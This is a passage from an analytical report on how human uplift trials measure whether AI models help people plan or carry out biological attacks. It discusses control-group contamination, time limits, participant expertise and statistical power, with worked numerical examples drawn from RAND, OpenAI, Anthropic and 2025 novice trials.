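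The RAND and OpenAI results may not conflict. RAND estimated that its study could detect only differences of about a point or more on its nine-point scale, so it could have missed a gain the size of the one OpenAI saw among experts on a ten-point scale. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but a true effect of a few tenths of a point, or even somewhat more, could have produced both results.

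### "At most a mild uplift"

The figure of 0.88 is the estimate for experts, not the upper limit that "at most" suggests, and the data are compatible with both larger and smaller effects. OpenAI said that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate gain. A better summary would have been "probably some uplift for experts, of uncertain size". OpenAI comes close to this in its discussion of the results, where it says that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase" experts' access to information about biological threats.

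The short version of the result spread more widely. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported that the model posed "at most" a slight risk of helping someone create a biological threat. The study had measured a gain in the accuracy of written answers, whereas risk also depends on materials, equipment and practical skill. OpenAI had tested none of these and suspected that they were the main obstacle.

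Reviewers have tended to emphasise the lack of statistical significance. Peppin and colleagues say the study found no statistically significant uplift and don't mention the footnote. They count the study among the evidence that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the result as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

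OpenAI soon changed the design. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o without refusals. Testing both versions with both groups let OpenAI separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals, which the January trial had mixed together. The card does not make clear whether the people with GPT-4o could also search the web, and it gives the pass rates only in a chart. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low.

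By the time of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI was also testing models without human participants, using questions about the same five stages and an AI grader to mark the answers. This is cheaper and exposes nobody new to the material, but it cannot measure uplift because it has no internet-only group. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) had already announced a study with OpenAI that would move from written answers to laboratory work, and noted that the earlier evaluations had covered only written tasks and text-only models.

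OpenAI's assessment of its models has also changed since GPT-4. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. It then treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such help. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three models in that family the same classification. Human trials have also found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to several leading models of 2025 roughly quadrupled novices' performance on one of the tests.

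## What control participants may use, and keeping AI out

Every trial has its own list of what the control group may use, and that list defines the baseline. If participants may watch laboratory videos but may not email a biologist, the trial measures what AI adds for someone who has the videos but no biologist to ask.

Two large trials from 2025 show how much the lists can differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a benchmark trial in which 57 novices worked on test questions and coding tasks on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices did practical work for eight weeks. The table compares their rules for controls with those of OpenAI's 2024 study.

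| | OpenAI | Benchmark trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Forbidden | Forbidden | Blocked |
| AI answers in search results | Forbidden | Avoided with Google's "Web" tab | Blocked |
| Online forums | Not specified | Not specified | Read-only |
| Email and messaging | Not specified | Not specified | Blocked |
| Main enforcement | Threat of disqualification; a proctor watching experts' screens | Logs of the trial's own AI platform | Firewalls on devices and network |

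### How the trials enforced their rules

OpenAI told its control participants that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features that Google was then adding to its search engine. A proctor in the room watched the experts' screens, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone watching the students' screens. About half of the students used language models every day outside the study.

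Controls in the benchmark trial used Google's "Web" tab, which shows ordinary links without the AI-written summary. This is simple to set up and explain, but a control who forgets to select the tab can get an AI answer at the top of the page. The platform that hosted the trial's models logged every query, which would have shown if a control used those models, but not if one opened ChatGPT in another window. The researchers say they cannot rule that out. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff working in person for an hourly wage with no performance bonus. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't address carelessness or the participants who did the coding tasks.

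The laboratory trial had the strictest rules. The researchers supplied laptops and phones, and firewalls blocked all known AI tools on them, including search summaries. Participants could use these devices only during their four-hour sessions, and software recorded what they did on them. The two groups worked in separate spaces.

Even a good firewall can let through AI-written text on ordinary web pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that such text, like AI built into search engines, can expose controls to AI influence, and suggests keeping them off certain search engines or websites. The list of sites to block also keeps growing. The laboratory trial let participants read Reddit but had to treat Reddit Answers, an AI tool on the same site, as a forbidden model.

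The open web can also contain the test answers. A few participants in the benchmark trial found questions from two of the eight test sets posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one, Humanity's Last Exam. For the other, LAB-Bench, where few questions could be found, they asked participants not to look at the answers. Leaks like these can make AI look less useful than it is, because control participants can find the answers without it.

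### Journals, video and other people

Controls in the laboratory trial could use search engines, image search, suppliers' websites, public databases, preprint servers, course platforms and open-access textbooks. The permitted list did not include journal subscriptions, which many university students have through their libraries. A model may have learned from books and papers that controls could not open, in which case library access would also have provided part of its measured benefit. Researchers could measure that part in a trial by giving half of the controls a university library login.

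However, access to specialist literature helps only people who can understand it. One control participant in the benchmark trial complained that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". Another spent time on a whole video course to learn how a standard software tool worked, and thought a chatbot could have explained it faster.

Video seems very important for practical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants' opinions predicted performance poorly in RAND's study, so the preference for YouTube doesn't prove that video helped the most. But limiting the control group to text would have removed the resource they valued most, and would probably have increased the measured uplift.

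The rules on contact with other people are harder to judge. Participants in the laboratory trial could read old forum threads but not post, and the researchers blocked email, chatrooms and messaging to simulate a novice learning alone. As a result, an AI model was the only thing in the trial that could answer a question about a participant's own failed experiment. Someone who can ask a knowledgeable friend probably gains less from AI than these novices did.

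One reason to bar participants from asking other people for help is that someone planning an attack has good reason not to discuss it with strangers. Another is that helpers vary in quality, which would add noise to the results. But many laboratory skills are harmless on their own, and beginners can ask about them on forums without arousing suspicion. The laboratory trial's estimate therefore applies better to a secretive individual than to a group that includes a biologist. RAND's trial used teams of three, so it was closer to the group case.

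### When everyone has the key paper

A single resource can change the baseline substantially, and this may have happened in the benchmark trial. People with AI outscored the controls on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a six-part design task that took up to 13 hours. On that task, the controls averaged 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the AI group averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant.

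Before participants started this task, the researchers gave all of them the published paper it was based on and up to two hours to study it. The researchers think this left less for the models to contribute, because participants, with or without AI, were reading one paper instead of searching the literature.

The explanation is plausible. When the researchers ran the models on the task on their own, without the paper, the models consistently found the right literature. The controls had therefore received a paper that a model could have found for them. One control also said that this task was more manageable without AI than the others because it involved less searching for information.

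The evidence is weak, though, because only 15 people did the task. The AI group did better on one part and worse on three others, which doesn't suggest a simple pattern. Refusals by the models may have hindered some people, and others may have relied on a chatbot when reading the paper would have worked better. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part, and graded the human answers on seven criteria instead of ten. That makes it harder to compare people with models working alone, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two groups, because both had the same incomplete instructions.

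A clean test would randomly assign participants to get the paper, AI, both, or neither. If AI helped a lot without the paper and little with it, the researchers' explanation would be right. Until someone runs that test, the result is mainly a warning to study designers, who often hand out background material to give everyone a fair start. If the hard part of a task is knowing what to read, the handout removes the difficulty that AI might have helped with.

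### An internet with or without AI

Researchers also disagree about whether control participants should have access to AI at all. The usual answer is no, but anyone with a browser can now use AI models, so a person denied access to a new model would probably use an existing one.

Suppose that 40% of people complete a task using an internet without AI, 60% complete it when they can also use the models already on the market, and 65% complete it when they can use a new model as well. Then:

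**whole effect of AI = 65 − 40 = 25 points**

**effect of the new model = 65 − 60 = 5 points**

Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The 25 measures how far AI has changed what novices can do. A company deciding whether to release the new model has reason to look at the 5, because people would still have the older models if the company withheld the new one. The second approach follows the idea of marginal risk that critics of the 2023 studies had used.

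Using only the second figure hides how small increases add up. If five models in a row each add 5 points over the one before, each release looks minor, but together they add 25 points. A developer's earlier releases also become part of the baseline for its next one, so more capable old models make the new one look less harmful.

How much this objection matters depends partly on whether the older models will remain available. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. But a company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, and in that case the 60% is partly the company's choice.

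Anthropic's "2023 level online resources" belong to the first approach. Researchers cannot send participants back to the web of 2023, but they can block AI tools, as the laboratory trial did. The controls can then use papers and tutorials from 2025 but not chatbots. Blocking AI tools is a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it doesn't represent what a novice in 2025 would do if one particular model were unavailable.

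A third group with an older model would let a trial measure both effects. In the example above, the three groups would score 40%, 60% and 65%, and readers could use whichever difference they needed. The drawback is that each group would be smaller, with 150 participants split into groups of 50 instead of 75.

The older-model group cannot replace the internet-only group. If people do equally well with the old and new models, both models may be useless or both may be very helpful, and researchers need the internet-only group to find out which. Gopal and colleagues had this problem when they compared two versions of Llama 2 without an internet-only group.

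Repeating a trial with the same older model each year would also show how much its users' lead over the controls changes for reasons other than the model, such as people getting better at using chatbots or the web getting more useful. Practitioners described rapidly evolving models and shifting user baselines among their challenges in interviews, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, the RAND edition of those interviews, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list standardized task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions. Both would make it easier to repeat the same comparison, provided the developer still offers the old model.

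### People who will not work without AI

It can also be hard to recruit people for an AI-free control group. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was measuring how much AI speeds up software developers, more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR concluded that its new data gave an unreliable signal.

Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and that 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers who had been in METR's earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

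METR thinks the refusals probably made the estimated speed-up too small, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing. Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save 10%, for an average of 25%. If half of the first group refuses to take part, the average among those who remain falls to 20%. Randomization doesn't fix this, because it only balances the groups among people who take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it struggled to time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

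Biology trials could have the same problem. The laboratory trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so a student unwilling to risk eight weeks without AI would not have taken part. Once the trial began, the two groups dropped out at similar rates. Twelve of the 76 controls and 13 of the 77 people in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions.

Habit could also inflate the estimated gain from AI. Someone who normally relies on a chatbot may be out of practice at searching, and may do worse as a control than a similar person who never picked up the habit. Part of the measured gain would then come from taking a familiar tool away from the controls.

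### How AI use by controls shrinks the estimate

A simple formula shows how far the measured effect shrinks because of contamination and because some people in the AI group never open the model:

**measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)**

Suppose that using AI raises a person's score by 20 points, and that 90% of the AI group and 15% of the controls use it. AI use then raises the AI group's average by 0.90 × 20 = 18 points and the controls' average by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. The trial would therefore measure an effect of 15 points instead of 20.

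Only 3 of the 5 missing points come from contamination. The other 2 are missing because a tenth of the AI group didn't use the model. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the trial is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the effect of having access to AI, including the chance that people won't use it, it should report 18 points.

Researchers who know both shares can run the formula backwards. Dividing 15 by 0.75 gives the original 20. But this works only under several assumptions:

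- Using AI is a yes-or-no matter, and researchers know who did it. In reality, a control who asks a chatbot one question gets much less help than someone who uses it every day.
- AI helps the users in both groups equally. That may fail if the controls who break the rules are the ones who most need help, or if they use a public model that refuses questions while the AI group has one that answers them.
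- Assignment to a group changes results only through AI use. Disappointed controls who stop trying would break this assumption.
- Controls don't benefit from AI second-hand, for example by copying a plan from someone in the AI group.

Under these assumptions, contamination can shrink an effect but not reverse it, as long as the AI group uses AI more than the controls do. A smaller effect is also harder to detect. Other things being equal, a trial needs about 1.8 times as many participants to detect a difference of 15 points as one of 20.

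### How often controls broke the rules

The best figures on compliance come from the laboratory trial, where researchers asked controls at the end, or when they left, whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. The researchers had no answer from the other seven. In the AI group, 75 of 77 used the models, and the other two withdrew within 48 hours without trying them.

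With four controls counted as users, the shares are about 97% and 5%, and the formula would reduce a true effect of 20 points to 18.4. If all seven controls who gave no answer had also used AI, the measured effect would be 16.6 points. Both figures exaggerate the loss because the formula counts one-off use the same as eight weeks of use. The researchers also repeated their analysis without the four controls who admitted using AI, and none of their conclusions changed.

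Participants may not admit to breaking the rules. The monitoring software covered the trial's own devices, and nobody could see what participants did on their phones at home. But for contamination to cut the measured effect to half the true one, about 36 of the 76 controls would have had to use AI as fully as the AI group did. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain why the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome.

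Pay also affects compliance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones because real attackers may be highly motivated, but acknowledges that bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. The benchmark trial paid hourly wages of $28 for written tasks and $50 for coding, which reduced the incentive to cheat but may also have reduced effort. For a trial about determined people, offering bonuses and monitoring participants' devices seems better, although it is more expensive.

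STREAM also advises researchers to report what they did to prevent violations and to describe notable cases. OpenAI announced that it would disqualify controls who used AI but did not say whether it had disqualified anyone, so readers have no number to use in the formula.

Preventing people from sharing help may require a different design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence one another. If classmates are bound to talk, for example, researchers can assign whole classes to work with or without AI.

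### What the AI group gets

The measured effect also depends on which tools the AI group has, and these have changed a lot. Participants in OpenAI's study had a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web. In the benchmark trial, the AI group could choose among several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a detailed report. Participants could request one report an hour and used the feature in 37.5% of their tasks.

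With a tool like this, the trial compares people who search for themselves with people who can also have a machine search for them. That comparison is realistic for 2025, but the result reflects both what the models know and what they can look up. To separate the two, a trial would need one group with a model that can browse and another with a model that can't.

Giving people several models has a similar drawback. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants may do better when they can check one model against another, but that this may not suit a trial meant to assess a single model. About half of the AI group in the benchmark trial said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. One participant did independent research when two models contradicted each other, as an attacker might also do. Other participants may forget that they can still search the web, which STREAM describes as overusing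 AI.

Both 2025 trials added models while they were running. The benchmark trial added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. The laboratory trial added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, because otherwise the result is an average over different treatments. The late additions probably made little difference, but a major release in the first week could have made the result much harder to interpret.

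Training can also widen the gap between the groups. If only the AI group gets a lesson in using chatbots, any biology in that lesson adds to the measured uplift, so STREAM suggests training everyone. The laboratory trial gave all participants four hours of instruction in using AI before assigning them to groups. The controls then could not use AI, and they had no matching lesson in searching the web.

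## Time limits and session structure

Researchers also have to decide how long participants may work. A long limit may let the internet-only group catch up, but AI's advantage may grow with time if it gets people past obstacles they could never clear by searching.

### How the gap changes over time

Let C(t) be the share of the internet-only group that has succeeded at a task after t hours of work, and A(t) the share of the AI group. Then:

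**uplift at time t = A(t) − C(t)**

The share of participants who have succeeded can't fall over time in either the AI group or the internet-only group, because a success still counts later. But the gap between the two shares can grow, shrink or change sign. A trial that counts successes only at its time limit measures the gap only at that moment.

Here is an invented example in which AI mostly saves time:

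| Hours worked | Internet only | AI group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 20 | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| 80 | 40% | 41% | 1 point |

Researchers testing the same people with the same model would correctly report that AI more than doubled the success rate if the limit were five hours. If the limit were 80 hours, they would almost certainly report no significant difference, which would also be correct.

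The table also shows how much time the AI saved, which can't be seen from the 80-hour result alone. The AI group reached a 25% success rate after 5 hours. If the internet-only group's success rate rose steadily between 5 and 20 hours, it reached 25% after about 16 hours, or 11 hours later.

In a second invented example, the searchers get stuck. Their success rate is 10% after 5 hours, 12% after 20 and 13% after 80, while the AI group's rises from 15% to 30% and then 45%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 18 and then 32, so a 5-hour trial would miss most of the effect. This could happen if the searchers find the right papers but can't understand them, while the AI group can keep asking for explanations.

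A short time limit can therefore exaggerate or understate what AI would add in the long run, depending on what keeps the control group from doing better. Researchers may not know what that is until they have run the trial.

### The limits trials have used

Most of the trials described so far gave participants between a few hours and a few months. Anthropic has also run several trials that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One of these had groups of 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which summarizes such trials at AI companies.

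| Trial | Work | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five written research tasks | One session of up to 5 hours |
| Benchmark trial | Test questions, coding and design tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Anthropic | A written acquisition plan | Up to 2 days |
| RAND | A written attack plan, in teams of three | Up to 80 hours per person over 7 weeks |
| Laboratory trial | Five practical tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |

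The laboratory trial allowed 156 hours, about 31 times the five hours in OpenAI's study, but its participants were under much more time pressure. Nearly everyone finished OpenAI's tasks, which took 20 to 30 minutes each, while very few completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that future studies may therefore need longer periods.

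How a trial divides its time also matters. After the reading period, participants in the benchmark trial's 13-hour task worked through its six parts in a fixed order. The first part had a one-hour limit and the others had two-hour limits, so someone who got stuck on one part could not use time left over from another. RAND's teams could divide their hours as they liked.

Participants in the laboratory trial could work on several tasks at once, but the researchers did not release the last task until session 23. That left 17 sessions, or 68 hours, for it and any other unfinished work. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days earlier than the controls, but because participants were dividing their time between tasks, this difference cannot be converted directly into hours of work saved.

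Mouton and colleagues suggested shortening their exercise by giving teams background information in advance or some initial ideas for their plans. This would also make the teams easier to compare but, like the paper handed out in the benchmark trial, it could remove the early work that a chatbot might help with most.

Equal time limits do not guarantee equal resources. In a dispute over a test that compared people against a model working alone, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, although both had roughly two hours.

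### Scores every half hour

Researchers can see more of the curve by collecting answers along the way. In the benchmark trial, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. The AI group's scores rose over time on most of the eight test sets, while the controls' scores stayed largely flat. The main exception was the 13-hour virology task, on which the AI group's scores fell slightly. (Unlike the share of people who have succeeded, a score can fall, because people sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.)

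These results look much more like the invented example in which searchers get stuck than the one in which they catch up. The AI group was ahead early on. On the three test sets where people had to select every correct statement from a list, its answers were closer to the right ones at every checkpoint. But ending the trial after half an hour would have missed part of the gain on most test sets.

This is good evidence that an extra half hour or hour of searching does not help novices much with questions of this kind, but it does not show whether an extra month would. The limit was an hour and a half for 168 of the trial's 210 tasks, which leaves time for only about three checkpoints. A beginner might need to read for several weeks before their score improves at all.

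The scoring may also have hidden some progress. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where participants had to choose exactly the right set of statements, the controls' average score was only 0.051 out of 1. A control who went from three mistakes to one would have scored zero both times. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, which gives credit for near misses. Graphing that measure over time would be a better test of whether the controls were learning than graphing their scores.

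Some control participants clearly got further with more time. One participant on the virology task had written nothing down for the first 15 to 30 minutes but was making decent progress after about 45. With a half-hour limit, this person would have seemed unable to do the task at all.

On one of the three coding tasks, neither group scored above zero within the five-hour limit. Both groups may have needed more time, or neither may have been able to do the task at all. Half-hourly measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities when every score is zero, so the trial can't show whether AI would eventually have helped.

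### Why people stop

A time limit affects results if people would have kept working, and done better, without it. OpenAI's limit seems to have had little direct effect, since 98 of the 100 participants finished, and the median time was 3.03 hours for experts and 3.16 hours for students. OpenAI still listed the limit as a weakness of the study because real attackers are unlikely to have one.

Finishing only means that a participant submitted an answer to every task. Most participants stopped with almost two hours left, even though their answers could have been better. Some may not have known how to improve them. Others may have thought them good enough for a paid exercise, or rushed the early tasks in case the later ones were harder. A longer session would probably have made little difference to people who had already decided to stop, but a reason to try harder might have led them to keep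 working.

People also stop early when they wrongly believe they are right, because they see no reason to use the remaining time. Both groups in the benchmark trial were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 35% in the control group and about 45% in the AI group.

The benchmark trial let people stop before the time limit if they thought they had made no substantive progress since the last checkpoint. This rule is humane and saves money, but the two groups may have applied it differently. People can always get another suggestion from a chatbot, which can feel like progress even when it isn't, while someone using a search engine may keep finding the same pages and give up. However, the AI group was more confident at every checkpoint, which could have led its members to stop sooner.

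If the internet-only group gives up sooner than the AI group, part of the measured uplift comes from AI keeping people at the task. That effect is real, but it matters much less for someone who would have carried on without AI than for someone who would have lost interest. Researchers can check for it by reporting both how long each group worked and how well it did.

Pay also affects when participants stop. The benchmark trial paid by the hour, which gave participants a financial reason to stay but not to work hard. A flat fee would have given them a reason to finish quickly. The laboratory trial combined hourly pay with a bonus for completing the protocol, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. That is high attendance for eight weeks of unfamiliar work, although attendance is only a rough guide to effort.

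None of these payments reproduces the motivation of someone who badly wants to cause harm. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that more time or stronger motivation, among other things, could conceivably lead someone to plan an attack with a model's help. Researchers could test how much motivation matters by offering a large performance bonus to a random half of each group. If the bonus raised the controls' scores much more than the AI group's, low effort among the controls would explain much of the original gap.

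### Security, cost and work at home

OpenAI kept its sessions short and supervised for security reasons, and made the experts' version of GPT-4 available only through a secure connection during the experiment. Supervising 50 experts for seven weeks would be far harder than supervising them for an afternoon, and few biologists would agree to take part for that long.

Researchers can best test what the technology can contribute by using a model without refusals, but that is also the model they least want people to use unsupervised for weeks. Anthropic gave people up to two days with a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed, but no trial in the table combines such a model with the many weeks of planning that RAND allowed.

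Longer trials are also harder to run. The 153 people in the laboratory trial spent a combined 22,600 hours or so on it, at 37 four-hour sessions each, while OpenAI's 100 participants spent roughly 300. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that laboratory studies can take months to plan and run, which is a serious problem for a company that wants results before it releases a model.

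When a study spreads the work over many days, participants could study the tasks between sessions. The laboratory trial prohibited this, with or without AI. If participants obeyed, the rule kept the amount of work roughly equal.

The ban also makes the trial less realistic, because a determined beginner would spend the evenings reading and watching videos. If the controls had more reading to do than the AI group, the ban may have held them back more and so increased the measured uplift. But the AI group could have used the evenings to ask questions about the day's failures, so the ban could instead have reduced the uplift. The eight weeks did at least give everyone time to think between attempts, which a single five-hour session does not.

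### Which attacker the limit represents

A limit of a few hours suits studies of whether a curious or impulsive person would get far enough to continue. Weeks or months suit studies of a committed group with money and patience. RAND's exercise is the closest match among the planning trials. For practical work, even eight weeks may be too short to represent such a group.

Time can also matter to patient attackers, because every additional month is another chance for the police to notice them, for the money to run out, or for a member to leave. In the first invented example, the AI group's advantage had almost disappeared by 80 hours, but an attacker who had to finish within 20 hours would still have benefited.

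Evaluators who agree about the whole curve can therefore disagree about the risk. Suppose that 70% of would-be attackers would give up after 5 hours, 25% after 20 and 5% after 80. Using the gaps from the first example, the average uplift would be:

**0.70 × 15 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 12.6 points**

If only 10% would give up after 5 hours, 20% after 20 and 70% after 80, the average would be 3.8 points. These percentages are invented too, and nobody has good data on the real ones. The calculation also treats everyone as equally dangerous, but the people willing to work for 80 hours are probably the most likely to cause harm. An evaluator who worries mainly about them has reason to give less weight to a large gap at five hours if the controls catch up later. Control scores stayed flat in the benchmark trial, however, so they may not catch up.

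Publishing results for several time points would let readers use the one that fits the attacker they have in mind. Researchers should still choose their main time point before the trial starts, because seeing the results first and then picking the hour with the largest gap between groups would tend to exaggerate the effect.

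## Participants' expertise and search skill

A few extra hours of searching help some participants more than others. A virologist who knows the name of a technique may find a description of it in minutes, while a beginner may search for hours without learning that it exists. Uplift trials usually describe participants by their training in biology, but search skill and skill with AI also affect the result. Search skill is the ability to find, judge and combine information online. Skill with AI includes asking useful questions and noticing wrong answers.

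### How each trait changes the AI advantage

Search skill mainly raises the internet-only group's scores. Suppose weak searchers score 3 out of 10 with the internet alone and 6 with AI, while strong searchers score 5 and 6.5. With the same model and task, a trial that recruited only weak searchers would find an uplift of 3 points, and a trial of only strong searchers would find 1.5. Strong searchers may also be better at checking what a model tells them, so they may keep some of their advantage when they get AI.

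Knowledge of biology could increase or reduce uplift. Experts already know some of the information a model would give them, so it adds less, but they also know what to ask. In a sample of chats from its 2024 trial, OpenAI found that the experts asked more detailed questions than the students. Novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know how to follow it up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offers this as one reason why strong models helped its participants so little in the laboratory.

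Skill with AI matters mostly in the AI group, since the controls cannot use AI. The benchmark trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that this skill can matter a lot. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI averaged 0.253 out of 1, while the best model working alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answers, but they had no way of knowing which model that was, and 83% tried to verify the models' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, copying the best model would have lowered the average, since novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211.

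Expertise and search skill are hard to separate because knowing a subject also makes people better at searching for it. White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) compared the search logs of experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*. They found that experts search differently, and they built a model that predicted a person's expertise from their search behaviour. Earlier research had suggested that experts are also more likely to find what they are looking for. A biologist in an internet-only group therefore starts out knowing more than a novice and also gets more out of the same search engine.

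### Do experts gain more from AI?

The idea that experts gain more comes largely from OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. This difference has several possible explanations.

Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 without refusals. OpenAI noticed that this version also wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures, and more readily cited sources, some of which it had made up. Longer and more detailed answers could have raised the experts' scores even on questions that the standard version did not refuse.

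OpenAI wanted a typical group of undergraduates, but the students it recruited were more educated and experienced than it expected, with a median age of 25. They also used AI much more often than the experts did, which should have narrowed the gap between the students' and experts' gains if practice with AI helps. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

A third cohort, of students with the unrestricted version, would have helped separate the effect of expertise from that of the model version. If those students had gained about 0.8 points, the model version would explain most of the difference. If they had gained about 0.3, expertise would be the better explanation. The difference could also be due to chance, because with four groups of 25 and similar variation in each, the standard error of the difference between two gains is about 1.4 times that of either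 gain alone.

There is little other evidence on experts. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial by Anthropic in which 30 experts worked in three groups and showed no significant uplift from Claude 3. With about ten people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. RAND's extra teams of beginners and of skilled AI users don't settle the question, because neither kind had similar internet-only teams to compare with.

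Whether novices or experts gain more from AI can also depend on how one measures the gain. If AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 20% and experts' from 50% to 65%, the experts gain more percentage points, but only the novices' rate doubles. A claim that one group "gains more" should therefore specify the measure.

### What the laboratory trial found

A moderator is a trait that changes the size of an effect, and statisticians look for one by testing for an interaction between the trait and the treatment. The laboratory trial tested several traits this way, but only on its cell culture task, which 42 of the 76 controls and 53 of the 77 people in the AI group completed. Too few people succeeded at the later tasks for a useful test.

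In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the estimated benefit of AI was smaller for people with more of the trait. Each ratio shows how much the odds ratio for AI changes with an increase of one standard deviation in the trait. (The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.)

| Trait | Change in AI's effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34–1.36 | 0.27 |
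| Self-reported AI experience | 0.57 | 0.28–1.16 | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39–2.27 | 0.90 |
| Number of YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27–1.65 | 0.38 |

None of these interactions is statistically significant, but the intervals are so wide that the trial could easily have missed an important moderator. For AI experience, the interval runs from a reduction of nearly three quarters in AI's odds ratio to an increase of 16%.

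The best estimates for biology and AI experience also point toward smaller benefits for more experienced people, the opposite of what OpenAI's raw figures suggest. People with more AI experience were somewhat more likely to succeed in the control group and somewhat less likely to succeed in the AI group. Neither pattern is statistically significant, so they are not a sound basis for a theory.

The trial provides even less evidence about trained biologists. Its survey scored biology experience from 0 to 30, and the average was 4.4 in the control group and 5.0 in the AI group. The analysis therefore compares people with almost no experience to people with slightly more.

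Reasoning ability predicted success. Each additional standard deviation on a puzzle test nearly doubled participants' odds of completing the task, after adjusting for their group. Participants averaged about 115 on this test, one standard deviation above the general population's average of 100, so people with average scores might have done worse in both groups. Only 127 people took the test, because the researchers gave it at the end of the study, after some participants had left.

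In the AI group, the amount of text that people exchanged with the models varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words), and it was not clearly associated with success either. AI skill could still matter, since a heavy user may be skilled or may be repeating the same question because nothing has worked.

### Why interactions need such large trials

Suppose that a trial has N participants, half of them with AI, and that individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect of AI is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. To learn whether experts gain more than novices, the researchers must split both groups in two and compare the experts' gain with the novices' gain. That calculation uses four averages, each based on only N/4 people:

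**standard error of the overall effect = 2σ/√N**

**standard error of the difference between the gains = 4σ/√N**

The second standard error is twice the first. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

If a trial needs 150 participants to detect an average gain of 1 point, it would need about 600 to detect a 1-point difference between experts' and novices' gains, such as 1.5 points for experts and 0.5 for novices. Detecting a half-point difference, such as 1.25 for experts and 0.75 for novices, would take about 2,400.

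The laboratory trial's results fit this arithmetic. For biology experience, AI experience and reasoning, the confidence intervals for the interactions are about twice as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as those for the traits' overall effects. The trial was underpowered to detect even the overall effect of AI, so it had little chance of detecting a moderate difference in that effect between participants with different traits.

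### Novices with AI against experts without it

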